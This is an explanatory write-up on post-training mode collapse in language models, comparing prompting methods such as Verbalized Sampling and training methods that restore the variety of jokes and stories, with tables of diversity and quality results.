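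Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling as a remedy for mode collapse that changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The full prompt tells the model to sample at random, either from all possible responses or only from unlikely ones with probabilities below 0.10. The user can then draw one joke from the five, using the stated probabilities as weights, or repeat the request to get more.

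The method relies on each request having its own most likely answer. A completely collapsed model asked for one coffee joke always returns the one about the mugging. If it's asked for five, it always returns the same list, but the list contains five different jokes. Zhang and colleagues argue that also asking for probabilities can lead the model to describe the range it learned in base training. For the four coffee jokes used earlier to illustrate typicality bias, an ideal answer would list all four with their base probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Drawing from that list would raise the effective number of jokes from the tuned model's 2.0 to the base model's 3.3.

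Their proof shows that such an answer is possible, but not that a model will give it. The list would need to include every joke the base model could tell, and a list of five leaves out nearly all. The stated probabilities would also have to be accurate, and some evidence suggests they can be. When Claude Sonnet 4 listed US states with probabilities, the averages over ten attempts closely matched how often each state appears in a large public set of training text. But there are only 50 states, and no complete list of jokes exists.

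In theory, a plain list should give more variety than a list with probabilities. Drawing evenly from the four coffee jokes gives an effective number of 4, compared with 3.3 for the base model. Probabilities should make the output more like the base model's, even when that reduces variety.

### Results for jokes

Zhang and colleagues tested ten tuned models on 100 subjects, such as octopuses, taken from Reddit's forum for dad jokes. For each subject, they collected 30 jokes by each method. Asking for single jokes took 30 requests, while plain lists and Verbalized Sampling each took six requests for five jokes. They kept all five jokes from each of these requests, so the stated probabilities could affect the results only by changing what the model wrote.

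The variety score is the average difference in meaning between two jokes on the same subject, where 0 means identical and 100 means unrelated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the quality of each joke on a scale up to 100. The last row is the average of the ten models.

| Model | Variety: single | Variety: list | Variety: with probabilities | Quality: single | Quality: list | Quality: with probabilities |
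|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.4 | 51.2 | 60.2 | 84.4 | 88.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0 | 53.8 | 63.4 | 77.8 | 88.0 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.4 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 88.5 | 86.7 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 58.6 | 62.6 | 81.4 | 77.8 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.0 | 58.0 | 60.2 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21.6 | 55.6 | 58.2 | 83.3 | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8 | 53.0 | 56.8 | 84.3 | 78.1 | 76.4 |
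| Qwen 3 235B | 28.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 83.2 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 81.1 |
| o3 | 49.2 | 63.6 | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 87.1 |
| Average | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 82.8 |

Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model for a list of jokes with a probability for each, roughly doubled their variety, but asking for a list without probabilities provided about 85% of that gain. Adding the probabilities raised the variety score in all ten models, by 2 to 10 points. Asking for one joke, then repeatedly for another in the same conversation, worked about as well as a plain list, with an average variety of 57.6 and a quality score of 84.2.

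Quality fell slightly on average, but the change varied a lot between models. Llama's score fell by eight points with Verbalized Sampling, while Claude 3.7's rose by six. A single model assigned these scores, so they can't show whether people would find the jokes equally funny.

DeepSeek R1 and o3, the two models in the table that Zhang and colleagues class as reasoning models, already gave fairly varied jokes when asked for one joke at a time. On poems, larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from the method as smaller ones did, but on jokes GPT-4.1 mini gained slightly more than GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

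People also compared pairs of jokes by Qwen 3 235B on ten subjects, rating their setups and punchlines from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Single requests averaged 1.83, plain lists 2.93 and Verbalized Sampling 3.01. The difference between the last two is almost certainly too small to distinguish from chance, because there were only 30 pairs for each method. The raters weren't asked whether the jokes were funny.

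The published examples show the gain in variety. When asked five times for a joke about cars, a model said each time that the car got a flat tyre because it ran over a fork in the road. With Verbalized Sampling, it gave five different jokes, including one about a Jedi who drives a "Toy-Yoda". One of the five reused the "two-tired" pun from ChatGPT's 2023 list. For jokes about drinking, single requests produced five versions of the atoms joke set in a bar. Verbalized Sampling produced jokes about a speaker who has lost three days on a whiskey diet and a ghost who learns that the bar doesn't serve spirits.

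Several of these are also old jokes, so part of the variety the method restores comes from recalling a wider range of existing jokes. Some of them don't work, such as one in which Snow White leaves her prince because he was always "taking her for Grunted".

### Six lists of the same five jokes

The variety score can be high for lists even when a model repeats the same few jokes. If a model gave the same five octopus jokes in all six lists, only 75 of the 435 pairs among its thirty jokes would be repeats. If any two different jokes were 70 points apart, the average would still be 58, about what the plain lists scored, compared with 70 for thirty different jokes. The large gain from lists could therefore come from models repeating five jokes on a subject instead of one or two.

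Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, measured how much repetition remains when researchers combine lists. They asked models to list every answer they could think of to many kinds of open-ended requests, and repeated each request until they had 50 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about seven answers per list, so 50 answers took about seven lists. On average, 24 different answers appeared among the 50, compared with about seven if the lists had all been identical. Gemini 3.1 Pro also averaged 24 different answers, and GPT-5.4 averaged 27.

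Lists from these recent models therefore overlap a good deal, but not completely. The requests weren't specifically for jokes, and an open-ended request such as "Tell me a joke" might produce more overlap than one that names a subject.

### How much of the base model's range returned

The table has no joke scores from a base model, so it can't show what share of the original range came back. Zhang and colleagues measured this for poems, using Tulu 3 70B and its Llama 3.1 base model. The base model scored 45.4 for variety. With single requests, the tuned model scored 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it scored about 30 at every stage.

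After DPO, Verbalized Sampling retained 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for single requests. Verbalized Sampling scored about the same before DPO, so the variety that DPO removed from single answers seems to have been suppressed rather than lost. The third that Verbalized Sampling did not recover was already missing by the end of SFT. It may be lost, or a different prompt might bring it back.

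It is not known whether jokes would follow the same pattern. A joke is easier to recall whole than a poem, so a list might recover more of a model's range for jokes than for poems. But it might recover less if the base model also knew many jokes that are too crude for an assistant. Zhang and colleagues report that their method doesn't make models less safe, which suggests that it wouldn't restore jokes that safety training had removed.

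### Whether the probabilities matter

Liu and colleagues compared Verbalized Sampling with their plain request for every possible answer, and left the method out of their main experiments because it did no better. Their measure combines variety with quality. A classifier first removes answers that mean the same thing as an earlier one, and a reward model then scores each remaining answer from 1 to 10. The result is

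coverage = (total quality of the different answers) / (highest possible total)

The table gives results for 92 open-ended questions, one of which is a request for a funny joke. The percentages are low because a full score requires 200 different, excellent answers.

| Request | Llama 8B, 50 answers | Llama 8B, 200 answers | GPT-4o, 50 answers | GPT-4o, 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every answer | 10.0% | 26.1% | 11.0% | 24.8% |
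| The same, with probabilities | 9.2% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 19.6% |
| Standing instruction to list every answer | 8.9% | 24.6% | 7.3% | 16.9% |
| The same, with probabilities | 9.1% | 25.5% | 7.3% | 17.5% |

The last row is closest to the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Asking for probabilities lowered the scores when the request was in the user's message, but left them unchanged or raised them slightly when it was in a standing instruction. For GPT-4o, the placement and wording of the request mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities.

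The two teams agree that asking for several answers in one conversation gives much more variety than asking for one answer in each of many conversations. They disagree only about whether probabilities add anything, and their tests differed. Zhang and colleagues asked for five jokes at a time and measured variety separately from quality. Liu and colleagues asked for as many answers as possible to all kinds of questions, used two older models, and gave little credit for an unusual answer if its quality score was low. Those scores came from a reward model that may have learned raters' typicality bias, so Liu and colleagues' measure could undervalue strange jokes.

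For a comedian, the extra instruction is probably not worth much thought, since a plain list already provides most of the gain.

However, answers in long lists tend to be worse and shorter. On another set of requests, Liu and colleagues found that 50 single answers from a randomly chosen model included about 14 different ones, with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Lists produced 28 different answers, but the average quality fell to 3.7. Answers later in a list were worse than earlier ones. On the 92 questions, answers from lists were about a third as long as single answers. A writer who asks for 50 jokes will probably get weaker ones near the end, and perhaps more one-liners than developed routines.

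Using several models also increases variety. In the same study, no model was the most varied on every request. The best single model reached 23.8% coverage, while picking the best model for each request would have reached 33.0%. A program that Liu and colleagues trained to pick a model in advance reached 26.3%. This is useful to someone who needs material, but it isn't evidence about whether tuning suppressed any one model's range.

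### What prompting leaves out

Karouzos and colleagues concluded from their comparison of Olmo 3 versions that changes made while running a model can't fix the loss of variety by themselves. This is compatible with the Verbalized Sampling results because the two studies tested different changes. Karouzos's team stopped the model from writing out its reasoning and found that separate answers to the same request remained similar. Verbalized Sampling has the model write a list of answers, so the earlier ones are in its context and it can avoid repeating them.

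If a "fix" means restoring all of the base model's variety, the poem results support the Olmo team, because a third of that variety was still missing. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) also supports them. The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time". They had a model judge label eight features of each story, such as its location, genre and main character's name, then measured how widely the labels varied.

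Researchers tried single requests, brainstorming before writing, and asking for several stories in one conversation with an instruction to make them different. The last method increased variety, but tuned models' stories were still much less varied than those of base models. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. Larger models may therefore be capable of more kinds of story but produce fewer of them after tuning.

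Together, these results suggest that tuning suppresses a large part of a model's range and that the prompts tried so far don't recover all of it. For jokes, the evidence supports only the first claim. Giving Gemma different characters to play in the Persona Generators test also made its jokes more varied, again without retraining, but that test had no base model to compare against either.

### Keeping the range during training

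Springer and colleagues think the trouble starts when SFT teaches a model two things at once. It teaches the model how to write a good answer, which developers want, and also what answers tend to be about, which they may not want if the examples are narrow. In a simplified form of their notation, the probability of an answer *y* is

P(y) = Σ R(z) × Q(y | z)

where *z* is a short description of the content, *R* is how often the model chooses that content, *Q* is how it turns the content into text, and the sum covers every possible description. For jokes, *z* might be "dentist, light-bulb joke" or "scarecrow, pun". If the SFT examples contain mostly puns, ordinary training changes *R* as well as *Q*, and the light-bulb jokes disappear.

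One remedy starts in base training. Researchers put a description before each document, covering details such as its topic, the kind of writing and the people in it, so the model learns to produce varied descriptions. During SFT, each example contains a prompt, a description and an answer, but the model learns only from the answer. It therefore still chooses descriptions much as it learned to from the far broader base text. The finished model responds to a prompt by writing a description first and then an answer to match.

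Springer and colleagues report that their method lost about a sixth as much variety as standard SFT. On the story test, their 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the gap between the standard tuned model and the base model. It was also more varied than standard models on NoveltyBench, the source of the 92 questions that include the request for a funny joke. But these scores cover many kinds of request, so they don't show how the jokes changed.

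The method can prevent the loss of range but can't reverse it in an existing chat model, because developers have to add the descriptions during base training. It does show that a model can learn to follow instructions while keeping most of its range. This suggests that narrow output results from how developers usually train models and isn't an unavoidable effect of making them useful.

Springer and colleagues also found that more SFT examples made standard models less varied. Skobelev and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned models on survey answers from many different people. Before fine-tuning, three of their four models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. Afterwards, those three came close to the human rate. Both findings would make sense if fine-tuning moves a model towards the variety of the data it is trained on.

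Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong a model's variety can be:

|chance of a match for the model − chance of a match for the human data| ≤ √KL

Here KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the human data. As the model fits the data better, the difference in variety has to shrink, but for jokes the guarantee is loose. Suppose a human collection has an effective number of 50 jokes, meaning two jokes picked at random match 2% of the time. If KL is 0.01, the model's chance of a match could be as high as 12%, an effective number of about 8. Guaranteeing an effective number of even 25 would require a KL of 0.0004, which is probably out of reach for whole jokes. The experiments are better evidence than the formula that this kind of training works, but they used surveys and code rather than jokes.

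A developer could apply the idea to comedy by fine-tuning a model on many people's answers to "Tell me a joke". The model's jokes would probably become more varied, but that wouldn't show whether it could already produce those jokes before the fine-tuning.

### Joking instead of refusing

*HumorReject* (2025) trains a model to refuse harmful requests with humour. After training, Llama 3 8B replied humorously to 95% of harmful requests, up from none, while its safety rate stayed near 100%.

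This result shows a change in the model's default response, but not that the model got better at comedy. The starting figure of zero comes from responses that weren't meant to be funny. If someone asks how to make a bomb and the model apologises, the apology isn't evidence of how well it could have joked. Before the training, the same model might have written a good joke about bomb-making instructions if the user had asked for one.

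The final figure also doesn't measure how good or varied the jokes were. A model that answered every harmful request with the same joke would score 100%. These jokes would count as refusals under Kim and colleagues' rule, because the user still doesn't get what they asked for.

The experiment separates refusal from solemn tone, two things people often complain about together. Developers can make a model's refusals less solemn without making the model less safe. That might be an improvement for comedians who objected to being lectured, but those who wanted dark material still wouldn't get it.

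### Puns that a model can't hear

Some comic skills may also be missing from the base model, in which case neither a prompt nor a fairer tuning method could bring them back. Puns that depend on sound are the most likely example. A language model receives each token as a number, which doesn't show how the token is spelled or pronounced. "Too tired" and "two-tired" sound the same to a person, but a model receives different numbers for them and has to learn from other text that they sound alike.

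Developers normally keep the same tokens throughout post-training, apart from adding a few special markers, so tokenisation should make puns that rely on sound harder for base and tuned models alike. It should matter much less for puns on one spelling with two meanings, such as the dentist's crown or the coffee that got mugged.

The jokes ChatGPT told most often in 2023 fit this idea. Four of the top five work through spelling alone: "outstanding", "dressing", "problems" and "make up". The fifth, about a cookie that felt crumbly, needs the reader to hear another word. Two of the failures, "a-cookie-dized" and "taking her for Grunted", look like attempts to match a sound. But these are only a few jokes, and puns on spelling may be more common on web pages, where people read jokes instead of hearing them.

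Models can also learn a good deal about sound from rhyming dictionaries, song lyrics and explanations of jokes. ChatGPT correctly explained the pun about the banana that wasn't "peeling" well, and all 16 models in the poetry study could rhyme thousands of words. Tokenisation makes sound harder to learn, but not impossible. New puns on unusual words should be hardest, because a model can recall a familiar pun without knowing how it sounds.

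Tokenisation can't explain everything that tuned models do badly. Llama 2 got worse at rhyming between versions of its RLHF training, which wouldn't have changed its tokens. A model that can't recognise puns based on sound could still tell a light-bulb joke or a story about three men in a bar, so the narrow range of jokes needs another explanation.

### Results that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would have a base model and its tuned version write jokes, then have people group the jokes by central idea and rate how funny they are. In one hypothetical result, the base model's dentist jokes contain an effective number of 40 ideas when it continues a page of unrelated jokes, while the tuned model's contain six when it is asked for one joke at a time.

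If some prompt with no dentist jokes to copy, such as a request for a list or a follow-up request, raised the tuned model's number to about 40 over many separate conversations, and people found the jokes as funny as the base model's, that would show that tuning had suppressed the range. If the number rose only to 25, that would show that tuning had suppressed the part that came back, but the rest would remain in doubt.

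The case for loss would be strong if the number stayed well below 40 with every prompt and sampling setting the researchers tried, then rose after more training on varied material other than jokes, such as stories or poems. That rise would mean the training had restored an ability the model once had. If the number rose only after training on new dentist jokes, the researchers might have taught the model those jokes themselves.

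If tuning didn't remove a skill because the model never learned it, the base model would fail too. Researchers could test this by prompting the base model with good sound puns, collecting a thousand attempts at new ones, and checking whether any work. Tokenisation would be a much more likely cause than tuning if the base and tuned models both succeeded with spelling puns but almost never with sound puns, and a similar model that reads individual letters did better with sound puns.
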